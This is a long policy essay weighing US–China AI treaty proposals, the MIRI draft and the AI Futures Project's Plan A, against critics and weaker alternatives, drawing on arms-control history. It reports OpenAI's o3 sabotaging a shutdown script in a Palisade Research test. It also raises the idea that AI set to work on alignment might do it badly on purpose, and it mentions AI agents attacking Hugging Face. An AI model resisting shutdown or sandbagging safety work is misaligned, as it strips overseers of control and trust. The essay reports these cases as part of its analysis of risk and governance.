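The plan's most burdensome demand on American companies is that nearly all AI research become public, so that competitors and outside auditors can see how a company trains each model and raise the alarm. Dozens of companies in many countries would then catch up with the frontier. The plan is designed to produce this result, to guard against a tiny group controlling the most powerful AI as well as against nobody controlling it. The United States would have to give China and everyone else the methods its companies have worked hardest to keep secret. It would lose its lead, while Alexander notes that China, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie.

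Openness could also backfire. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers who share everything will eventually find an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI can run on modest hardware. Defenders of the plan replied that it does much to slow new algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether a model was safe. The Consortium does steer developers towards larger data centres and away from cleverer methods, since a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

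Americans would lose some privacy too, because governments would get physical access to the data passing through companies' chips to check how the chips are used. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that consumer services that fully guarantee not to store users' data could run on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while services without that guarantee could run on up to 100 billion. People couldn't run the best models on their own machines either, because Plan A bans further advanced open-weight models. One of its authors replied that the plan would still work without that ban and with much more private capacity, and that surveillance would be worse if the race continued.

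The United States would be able to see inside every Chinese frontier lab and would have several more years to solve the safety problem. Kokotajlo and his coauthors estimate that it would also give up far less than under the MIRI draft. Hamamoto reports that the American economy in their scenario grows by about 50% in 2032, compared with a usual rate of around 3%. Such figures come from their own economic model, and they say they are uncertain about them.

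Eli Lifland, who helped write Plan A, estimates that its slowdown would give a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 25% in a race at nearly full speed, according to Hamamoto. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. They are useful mainly for showing that even one of the plan's own authors thinks it would fail to prevent a takeover more than a quarter of the time.

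### If the deal collapses

Plan A lets the world keep building data centres but limits what companies may train in them. In the scenario, the world has compute equal to 60 billion H100s by 2034. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal broke down, a country could immediately turn all that hardware to building better AI, and progress might be much more sudden than if there had never been a deal.

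One proposed safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", adapted from nuclear deterrence. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build its own in Canada. According to Forethought, each country's chips would work only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If either country caught the other cheating, it could stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres. Hamamoto adds that if either side tried to seize the other's machines, the owner would destroy them first. In each case, the cheating country would lose the computing power that made cheating attractive, and the target would be hardware rather than a city.

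This is probably the strangest obligation in either proposal. By the mid-2030s much of the American economy would run on AI, and Beijing could cripple it by triggering the destruction of the chips. Washington would have the same power over China, but the threats would balance only if both economies depended equally on their chips. *Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that if China's economy depended less on them, Beijing might gain by setting off the destruction. China would have to worry about an unstable American president doing so on a whim.

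The same critic sees a weakness in the nuclear comparison. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but evidence of a dangerous step in AI would be more like the judgment of a group of experts who often disagree. A government's threats against real cheating would therefore be less credible, and it could more easily carry one out by mistake or under a pretext.

The authors don't expect governments to adopt their plan. Hamamoto reports that five of them put the chance of something like it happening at 3% to 15%, and the chance of a continued race at 25% to 50%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy needs. He also cites the authors' estimate that the agreement would have a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or suffering serious damage within ten years. That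 risk should worry a president more than the low odds of adoption, which depend heavily on what presidents decide.

| | MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Plan A (AI Futures Project) |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that brings superintelligence closer | All new training for about a year, then any model above a shared ceiling |
| For how long | Until safety conditions are met, possibly for decades | The ceiling rises from 2030 to 2035, holds until 2040, then rises again |
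| What becomes of the American lead | The United States cedes it, though companies keep their existing models | Public research lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up |
| Who enforces | The United States and China lead a coalition that can use sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt a project | National regulators, under inspection by the other side, with the threat to destroy new data centres behind them |

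### Why Plan A's authors would not halt indefinitely

The AI Futures Project also sketches an indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S. The project's main objection to the plan is that a halt would collapse before achieving anything. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI halt also collapsed, the race would start again, possibly with worse relations between the governments than before.

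Waiting also makes cheating more dangerous. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that no pause can stop every secret project, and that the longer a pause lasts, the more likely one of them is to succeed. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms improve. Once a few scattered machines are enough to train a dangerous model, governments could enforce a ban only by monitoring nearly everyone's computers. Alexander adds a point missing from the scenario's main text, that advanced AI might help prevent other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Plan A therefore calls for the parties to use the time a deal gives them and to finish within a decade or two.

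Plan A would have the world build AI systems as capable as its best experts, lock them in guarded data centres and put them to work on alignment. Scher and colleagues had already considered using AI to solve alignment, which they call an irresponsible gamble. The systems might be unable to solve the problem, or they might be misaligned themselves and do the work badly on purpose. The MIRI draft is meant to stop development before anyone builds such systems.

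A president choosing between the two would have to judge which is more likely to fail: a treaty that may have to last for decades, or the safeguards on a very large number of machines as clever as the people guarding them. The history of arms control provides some evidence about treaties, but nobody has experience guarding such machines, which is a reason to be wary of confident claims about Plan A's safeguards.

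The AI Futures Project doesn't hold its preference for Plan A very firmly. In the discussion below its announcement, one of the plan's authors called the indefinite halt a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, dated 1 December 2026, argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or a halt, for which it links to the MIRI draft. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, but it would also use up some of America's lead before China had agreed to anything. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed set on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

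### Who decides what is allowed

*Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A mainly for being only half a deal. The plan explains at length how each government would see the other's chips and how each could destroy them, but it explains almost nothing about how the two governments would settle, without resorting to destruction, what companies may do with those chips.

In one example from the essay's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job and could be worth a great deal of money. But regulators judge a model safe by studying it before release, and their findings would mean little if it kept learning afterwards. The Chinese regulators think the research is fine, while the American ones want to ban it. The dispute reaches the president, who calls Xi, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other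 until Xi agrees to a ban on condition that the United States accepts one too. More generally, countries in the scenario ban whatever most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

One critic objects that agreements are supposed to reduce what governments have to fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system was designed to do for trade. Neither Washington nor Beijing would want to put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle their disputes. The critic also doubts that the lack of a procedure for settling disputes is an oversight, because any procedure Washington could accept would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

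One of the plan's authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had chosen well, but would adopt a better system if somebody proposed one. The team believes that even without a better system, public research and mutual deterrence would be a large improvement on the present. The critic replied that the lack of structure would itself discourage governments from signing, because the risk of an AI takeover is diffuse and uncertain, while the power each would hand to its rival is concrete.

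Both have a point. Without a deal, the president and Xi could have the same argument while knowing much less about what each other's companies were doing. But today neither could end it by shutting down most of the other's computing power.

The problem is much smaller for the MIRI draft. Someone would still have to decide which research counts as dangerous, but a fixed limit on training needs few new decisions, and it stays in place if Washington and Beijing can't agree to change it. Plan A's rising ceiling needs a new decision at every step. The simplest fix would be to allow nothing new until both governments approve it. Washington could then block any Chinese advance it thought unsafe, but Beijing could block American ones, and might demand concessions on tariffs or Taiwan in return for its approval. If everything were allowed unless both governments objected, American companies would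 be safe from that pressure, but either government could protect a dangerous project by refusing to object.

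## Why opponents say a treaty would favour China

Opponents doubt that better drafting could make a treaty work, because they expect the United States to obey it and China to cheat. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes this case most fully. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They see "essentially zero" chance that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

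Other opponents object only to negotiating now. They want the United States to widen its lead first so that it can negotiate with China from a stronger position. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, took roughly this view in May 2026. A president who accepts this argument should wait, whereas one who believes China will always cheat should give up on a treaty for good.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, opposes an open-ended pause on superintelligence but not diplomacy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, were among the first to sign (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent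 Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven) quotes Pethokoukis's reply that such a ban would slow innovation, strengthen bureaucracies and "hand an enormous advantage to China". But five months earlier, in *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (Pethokoukis, 2025), he had urged the AI powers to start talking at once about how each might act as superintelligence approached.

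An American ban that China ignored would help China. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A treaty is supposed to make China pause as well, so opponents also need to show that the treaty would fail to do this.

### One-sided enforcement

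Dodge and Hochberg's main argument is that American courts and regulators would make American companies obey a treaty, more or less, while in China the Communist Party stands above the courts and could make sure that Chinese labs did not obey. Dodge and Hochberg say Beijing wants AI arms control partly because it "intends to cheat". They see the same pattern in trade, where China has used state power to protect its companies at home while selling into markets whose governments enforce the rules.

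Opponents are mostly right about American law. The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land. An AI treaty would probably also need an act of Congress, and once that passed, prosecutors could charge a company that broke it, and an employee could take the evidence to a newspaper. A large American project would be hard to keep secret for long, while nobody in Beijing faces comparable pressure.

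However, treaties between great powers have never depended on the other side's courts. The Soviet Union had no independent judges to enforce its nuclear agreements, so American negotiators relied on satellites, inspectors and the threat of building more weapons. Party control also helps with enforcement, since Beijing could probably shut down a lab faster than Washington could. The more important difference is that China could cheat in secret more easily, and how much that matters depends on whether the United States could detect the cheating.

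A country that complies with a treaty can also prepare for the other side to cheat. When President Kennedy asked the Senate to approve the nuclear test ban in 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the government kept its weapons laboratories strong, improved its monitoring and stayed ready to resume the banned tests. An AI treaty could similarly let the United States keep its chips and a plan for restarting training. But the country might struggle to keep its researchers, because few good scientists want to work in a laboratory where they can't do research.

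### Who gains from a limit

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China is behind in AI models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, similarly describes China's interest in safeguards as largely a wish to reduce the American advantage. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown in September, UnHerd published a reply titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026).

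As Dodge and Hochberg put it, this argument assumes that China cheats. If both countries kept the treaty, the effect would depend on its terms. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. In a freeze, the Americans keep the better models for as long as it lasts. If both countries work at half speed, the lead grows to a year, because China needs twice as long to make the same progress. But if both may advance to a common limit, the Americans reach it first and wait while the Chinese catch up.

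The MIRI draft is close to a freeze, since its training limit is below what both countries have already used. Plan A would deliberately close the gap between them by setting a common ceiling and making most research public. The objection is therefore right about Plan A, as its supporters admit, but much weaker against the MIRI draft.

Even a freeze could leave the United States worse off. China could narrow the gap by stealing American models or training its own on their outputs, unless the treaty stopped that too. And if the American advantage in chips would otherwise have widened the lead, as Anthropic expects, the United States would give up that larger lead.

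China also has less reason to sign a treaty that favours the United States. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten China's trade to get one. The United States might have to let China close part of the gap, and the president would have to decide how much of the American lead to give up for a safer world.

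### A technology with too many uses

Arms control usually works by counting weapons and capping the number. Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to apply this method to AI, which they see as a general industrial capability. Within a single day, one model could produce a legal brief, write phishing emails and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no change. They add that countries compete over chips, electricity and engineers, and that none of these suits inspections or ceilings. (They disclose that Claude wrote most of this part of their article, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.)

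The example shows convincingly that inspectors could not police how people use a model, but a treaty could limit production instead. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer were in refrigerators, foams and solvents all over the world. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments capped output at a fairly small number of chemical plants rather than inspecting refrigerators. The MIRI draft would likewise limit chips and training runs.

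Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on controlling chips. They could fairly answer that watching what leaves factories in friendly countries is easier than searching a rival's territory, and that even export controls are going badly. They cite a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents that found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. Anthropic, which would like a verifiable slowdown, has also conceded, in a report that Goldstein quotes, that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". But inspections would add to what Washington learns from enforcing export controls. If the choice is between controls alone and controls with inspections, the fact that chips can be hidden is not a reason to reject inspections.

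A better argument about what Americans would give up is that AI has so many uses. Limiting it could affect hospitals and factories, which a limit on warheads does not. In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF makes this argument against an American bill to ban superintelligence. He says more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Existing models could stay in use under either of the detailed treaty proposals, so Americans would lose only future improvements, but those could be very large. There is also no obvious substitute for a more capable model, whereas chemical companies found substitutes for ozone-destroying gases within a few years.

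### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes under an international agency. Dodge and Hochberg call this "Atoms for Peace" programme a discouraging precedent, because some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. In the best-known case, India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States, after promising both countries to use them peacefully.

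Opponents say that under Cold War treaties, a government willing to cheat learned more about the restricted weapons than one that complied. They expect shared governance of AI to favour China in the same way. In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they think would let Beijing write rules that delay the leading country and require it to share its methods.

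But Eisenhower's programme was designed to spread nuclear technology, giving countries reactors and training in return for a promise of peaceful use. A treaty that stops AI development doesn't have to involve sharing technology. The MIRI draft would restrict publication, although it also offers AI infrastructure to countries that join, which is a little like Eisenhower's offer. The precedent is a stronger argument against Plan A. Technology also spreads without a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg themselves think DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models.

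Some of Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence points to a danger that export controls can't reduce. They describe an experiment in which the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether models would let themselves be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that it is very important to control the spread of such systems. But o3 is an American model, and keeping chips from China does nothing to make its successors safer. They discuss China's power thoroughly but say little about the risk of an American company losing control of its own system.

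### How past treaties failed

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, submarines or an air force. During the 1920s Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. Allied inspectors left in 1927. In March 1935 Hitler announced an air force and conscription, and three months later Britain signed an agreement allowing Germany a navy 35% the size of its own. Dodge and Hochberg rightly stress that other governments knew about the violations but lacked the will to act. An American president should worry at least as much about how Washington would respond to Chinese violations as about whether it could detect them.

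Versailles is a poor example of their argument about law, though. Until 1933, the Germany that was violating the treaty was a parliamentary republic with working courts. In 1931 Germany's highest court sent the editor Carl von Ossietzky to prison for publishing an article about the secret air force. German judges protected the violation because much of the country thought the treaty was unjust. The victors had imposed it without accepting similar limits themselves, so Germany had little to lose if it collapsed.

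The Soviet biological weapons programme is stronger evidence for the opponents. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Soon afterwards the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation, as cover for a much larger weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

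Like AI development, biological weapons work can be done in ordinary-looking buildings with equipment that has civilian uses, which complicates verification. But the Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections, so its failure mainly shows that unverified promises are unreliable. Everything Trump and Xi have announced on AI is an unverified promise. The United States was also fortunate that it barely needed the biological weapons it gave up, because it had a nuclear arsenal, whereas it has a greater need for frontier AI.

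The United States sometimes got a better result when it could see a violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation for years, but agreed in 1989 to tear the radar down because it wanted further agreements. But under the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, Washington accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile, failed for five years to change its behaviour, and then withdrew. During that time American forces went without such missiles, while China, which had never joined the treaty, built hundreds. Dodge and Hochberg fear this kind of one-sided restraint, which happened here even though the United States had detected the cheating.

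Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, saying that four more countries have acquired the bomb since it took effect. The count is a little unfair, because Israel probably had a weapon already, and Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. Only North Korea joined, cheated and left. Nuclear weapons also spread less than Kennedy feared in 1963, when he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The article's better point is that American protection did more than the treaty to keep allies from building bombs. Washington can't offer similar protection from cyberattacks, which happen constantly, so it would be harder to persuade other countries to give up advanced AI.

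### Gray's thesis and the treaties that worked

Dodge and Hochberg take their general theory from the strategist Colin Gray, whose *House of Cards* (1992) argued that arms control must fail. In Gray's view, countries that might go to war with each other are too hostile to agree on anything important, and countries friendly enough to agree don't need arms control.

The obvious counterexample is the test ban, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. It banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect an explosion with its own instruments. It allowed underground tests, partly because Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered three. The parties largely kept it. But Gray could reply that it limited very little, since the United States conducted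 most of its nuclear tests after signing, underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but didn't slow the arms race.

The START treaties did cut arsenals. The first, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, and both met the limit by 2001. New START later set a lower limit. Inspectors counted warheads on individual missiles, and the two sides exchanged data on where their weapons were. Gray's theory explains part of this history, because the first treaty came as the Cold War was ending and Russia suspended New START during its war in Ukraine. But the United States and Russia were plainly adversaries again after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and inspections still continued for six years, until the pandemic stopped them.

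Gray's claim is hard to test, because his supporters can always say that a successful treaty was between countries that weren't real enemies or covered weapons that didn't matter. The more modest claim that governments will not give up what they think they need to survive fits the record well, but it leaves open whether Beijing thinks it needs superintelligence.

The Montreal Protocol offers some direct evidence about China's compliance with treaties. Governments have phased out nearly all the chemicals it covers. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members refused to trade the chemicals with countries that stayed out. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising. A year later, measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Beijing cracked down on the companies breaking the rules, and emissions fell. But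 the Chinese government had little reason to protect a few makers of insulating foam, and it would have far more reason to protect a military AI project.

Under the successful treaties, outsiders could detect a serious violation, and each government thought the limits would hurt it less than unrestrained competition would. The United States could also respond in kind if the Soviet Union cheated on nuclear weapons, which gave Moscow a reason not to. The United States could do the same if China cheated on an AI treaty, provided American companies kept their chips and staff. Experts disagree about whether outsiders could detect a violation of an AI treaty. The limits would require sacrifices, so the American and Chinese governments would probably accept them only if both took the risk of losing control of AI seriously.

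Even supporters worry that there isn't enough time to build a verification system. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that earlier ones took decades to build. Individual negotiations have been much quicker. The final talks on the test ban took less than two weeks, and those on intermediate-range missiles about six years. But the negotiators already had seismometers or satellites that could do much of the checking, and AI inspectors would start with much less.

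### Waiting for a larger lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the case for extending America's lead before bargaining. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, but powerful AI may do this work instead. A government could also deploy a new military capability within weeks of it appearing in a model. If a Chinese lab had first built a system like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before defenders had anything comparable.

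Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic argues that a lead is good for safety, and that governments hesitate to regulate companies in a close race. It says Chinese labs are less careful. When American government testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic wants the United States to build a 12- to 24-month lead by 2028, and says talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it would profit from this policy.

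Bauschard (2026) agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he questions whether a small lead in AI models would bring military dominance. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage.

The historical evidence that a large lead produces a deal is mixed. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But the United States was well ahead when they agreed on the 1963 test ban. A country that is far behind may badly want a deal, or it may refuse one until it has caught up.

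The time for waiting is also limited. By September 2026 Amodei thought AI was advancing much faster, because models were helping to build their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he discussed the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the whole internet. He called for companies in democracies to slow down together, and for their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He said the United States need not lose its lead by doing so. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted Washington to pursue coordination with China while keeping its export controls. If his warning is even roughly right, the danger could arrive well before the lead that Anthropic hoped to have by 2028.

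The United States could prepare for an agreement while trying to extend its lead in AI. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises a report from the think tank IFP, favours extending that lead to gain time and leverage. IFP also recommends that the government use its new dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement, so that the two countries would already have inspection methods to work from if talks became urgent.

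## The case for steps short of a treaty

Several analysts want to reduce the dangers of AI without a binding agreement with China, because they think one is either out of reach for now or a mistake. Their proposals range from having the United States and China share information about testing to having each threaten the other's data centres. Few of these proposals would limit how powerful a model anyone may build. For people who fear losing control of AI, the value of these steps therefore depends largely on whether they would make a later treaty easier or harder to reach.

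### Safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, doubts that the two countries could agree on anything binding at present. He proposes that each government test its own companies' models and demand safeguards for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and treat any binding agreement as a bonus.

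Nobody in either country knows how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, so Sheehan argues that Americans would gain more from both countries getting better at safety than from both making the same promise. They would also gain from safer Chinese models, since a disaster in one country could easily spread to the other. For example, he thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. He also thinks Washington could learn from China's four years of registering and testing models, although he wouldn't copy its censorship.

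Talks would also help each side learn about the other's precautions. Leaders who know nothing about these will tend to assume the other side has none, and will feel pressure to drop their own. Chinese officials could lie about their precautions, but Sheehan says that over the course of a dialogue it often becomes clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, which is useful evidence even if it guarantees nothing.

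The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is a small precedent. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the US and China negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but not whether to follow it, because each already thought it was a good idea. The approach is weak because it works only where a government would restrain itself anyway, so it would not stop a government that wants a larger training run.

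Parallel measures would therefore not affect chips, training or the American lead. They would probably make a treaty somewhat easier, since officials who had compared tests for several years would at least agree on what they were trying to prevent. Sheehan admits that his approach may be insufficient, in which case governments would "need to adapt quickly". They may not have time to do so if the danger is only a year or two away.

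Other proposals would include more countries. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), the Swiss diplomat Thomas Greminger supports a "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk", in which governments would agree on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and joint responses. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a similar "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

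As described so far, the Manchester Compact would set out principles but no caps. Washington may object even to that, given its resistance to AI governance at the G20. Still, regular disclosure and outside checks would be useful practice for a treaty that required inspections. But governments might sign the compact and consider the problem dealt with.

### Narrow talks under pressure

Chris McGuire is much less hopeful about Beijing in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He led work on US-China AI policy in President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. Before the May summit, he advised Trump to talk to China only about AI safety, while closing every loophole in export controls on chips and chip-making tools.

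McGuire thinks China's leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. He says that at the 2024 Geneva talks, Washington sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and they believe that concessions to Washington weakened the Soviet Union.

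He also points out that China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. He says American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance before the crisis, then signed the hotline agreement and the test ban within a year of it. This slightly overstates the contrast, because both countries had already signed the 1959 treaty banning military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, though that treaty required them to give up very little.

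McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude. Washington could loosen its controls and hope for good faith, wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change minds, or widen its lead until China wanted limits. He favours widening the lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. If Beijing saw a large and growing gap and felt threatened by American systems, it might accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on the United States. He argues that it would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect superior American AI to catch it cheating.

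The problem with this as a route to a treaty is that a president with a two-year lead would have less reason to accept any limit on American companies, and those companies would presumably say so. McGuire's pressure campaign would restrict China's access to compute but leave American development unrestricted until there was an agreement.

Scott Singer, a colleague of Sheehan's at Carnegie, also wants narrow talks but expects more from them in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He thinks China has changed since Geneva. Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. Singer would start the talks with how to test models, including how to organise the "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. Neither side would reveal the prompts it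 uses to extract sensitive data, or the specialist biological knowledge it feeds into models.

McGuire, Singer and Sheehan all oppose trading chips for safety promises. McGuire argues that more chips would help China catch up, and that the United States would then have to hope China kept its word and did not turn its new capabilities against Americans. Sheehan argues that safety is a hard and constantly changing problem, and that a government that works on it only as a concession will do it badly. If Chinese officials want only such a trade, he would walk away.

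Both reasons are good. The trade is also lopsided, because China could keep using the chips for years after it stopped keeping its promise. But if chips are not on offer, Beijing gains only whatever safety the talks produce. That may be enough to persuade China to join an exchange about testing, but probably not to give up a model it wants to build.

The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to also address the speed of AI development. It suggested that American officials begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from the Chinese side. The two governments would then set up an emergency channel, define the kind of "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down, and meet regularly to discuss how to do it. They would also publish their research on keeping AI under control. The think tank argued that the United States might benefit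 from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their own models safer.

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from the Chinese side. Shortly before the talks, a post by China's state broadcaster said the two countries should distinguish such threats from mere technological competition, and that any rules must apply equally to American companies. Trump and Xi announced a channel and further exchanges but have not published a definition of such a threat. Until they agree on one, either government can dismiss the other's warnings as an attempt to hold it back.

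### Trading the chip controls

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and a colleague of McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider the trade that McGuire rejects. He supported the chip controls in 2023. In 2026, after eight days in China on a book tour, he argued in *The New York Times* that they had failed and that Washington should seek a safety agreement. That May, he told *The Wire China* that he would not give up the controls unilaterally but would loosen or even remove them in exchange for a joint regime to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists.

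Mallaby thinks the Biden administration concentrated on the wrong danger, that China might use powerful AI against the United States. He argues that deterrence could handle that threat, as it did with the Soviet Union. He considers an attack by criminals or terrorists more likely, and says preventing one requires China's help because Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download.

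He illustrates this with a recent cyberattack in Mexico, which he discussed with McGuire on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. The attackers were using Claude and ChatGPT, and Anthropic and OpenAI cut off their access after finding out. Nobody can cut off access to a model that an attacker has already downloaded, and the attacker can remove its safeguards.

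Under Mallaby's plan, each government would review powerful models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would allow open-weight versions. He thinks other countries would have to accept these rules, since none can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. In return they would get access to AI, as countries without nuclear weapons got civilian nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also thinks the United States would give up little, because the controls have left China only about six months behind.

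Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who debated Mallaby, doubts the nuclear comparison because a reactor looks different from a bomb, while the same AI model can have acceptable and unacceptable uses. That would make it hard to define what a treaty forbids. Mallaby's rule against open weights partly avoids this difficulty, since inspectors can easily see whether a company has published a model. But the rule might conflict with American law. McGuire, who agrees that powerful open-weight models are dangerous, warns that restricting them raises free-speech problems.

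McGuire's main objection is that Washington shouldn't make concessions to get something China already wants. No government gains if a model helps terrorists make a biological weapon, so the United States and China could cooperate to prevent that while competing fiercely over chips. He also expects chip controls to hurt China more as frontier models need more compute.

He is right about biological weapons, which could cause a pandemic anywhere, but cyberattacks are different. Mallaby suggests that Beijing might restrict a model like Mythos at home, to protect its own networks, while letting an open-weight version go abroad, where it would mostly cause trouble for the West. Open-weight models are also central to China's strategy for winning users overseas, so Beijing might well want something in return for banning them.

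It is less clear that China would keep such a bargain. Mallaby bases his view on about thirty conversations, mostly with people at companies and research institutes. One chief executive told him he was unsure how much longer his company could keep its models open. But Mallaby's translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster.

If Washington did make an offer, rented computing power might be a better concession than chips because Washington could withdraw it. McGuire notes that Chinese companies can legally train models on American cloud services, and that the United States could in principle cut off their access. It couldn't, however, take back any model the companies had already trained.

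Mallaby's regime would limit what companies release but not what they build. China could use the extra chips to race towards superintelligence in private, and the United States could do the same with its own chips. The regime would have mixed effects on a later treaty. Both governments would gain experience in reviewing models, and other countries would already belong to a joint system. But the United States would have used its best bargaining tool to address the threat from terrorists, and would have less to offer when it wanted China to limit its own development.

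### Preparing to slow down

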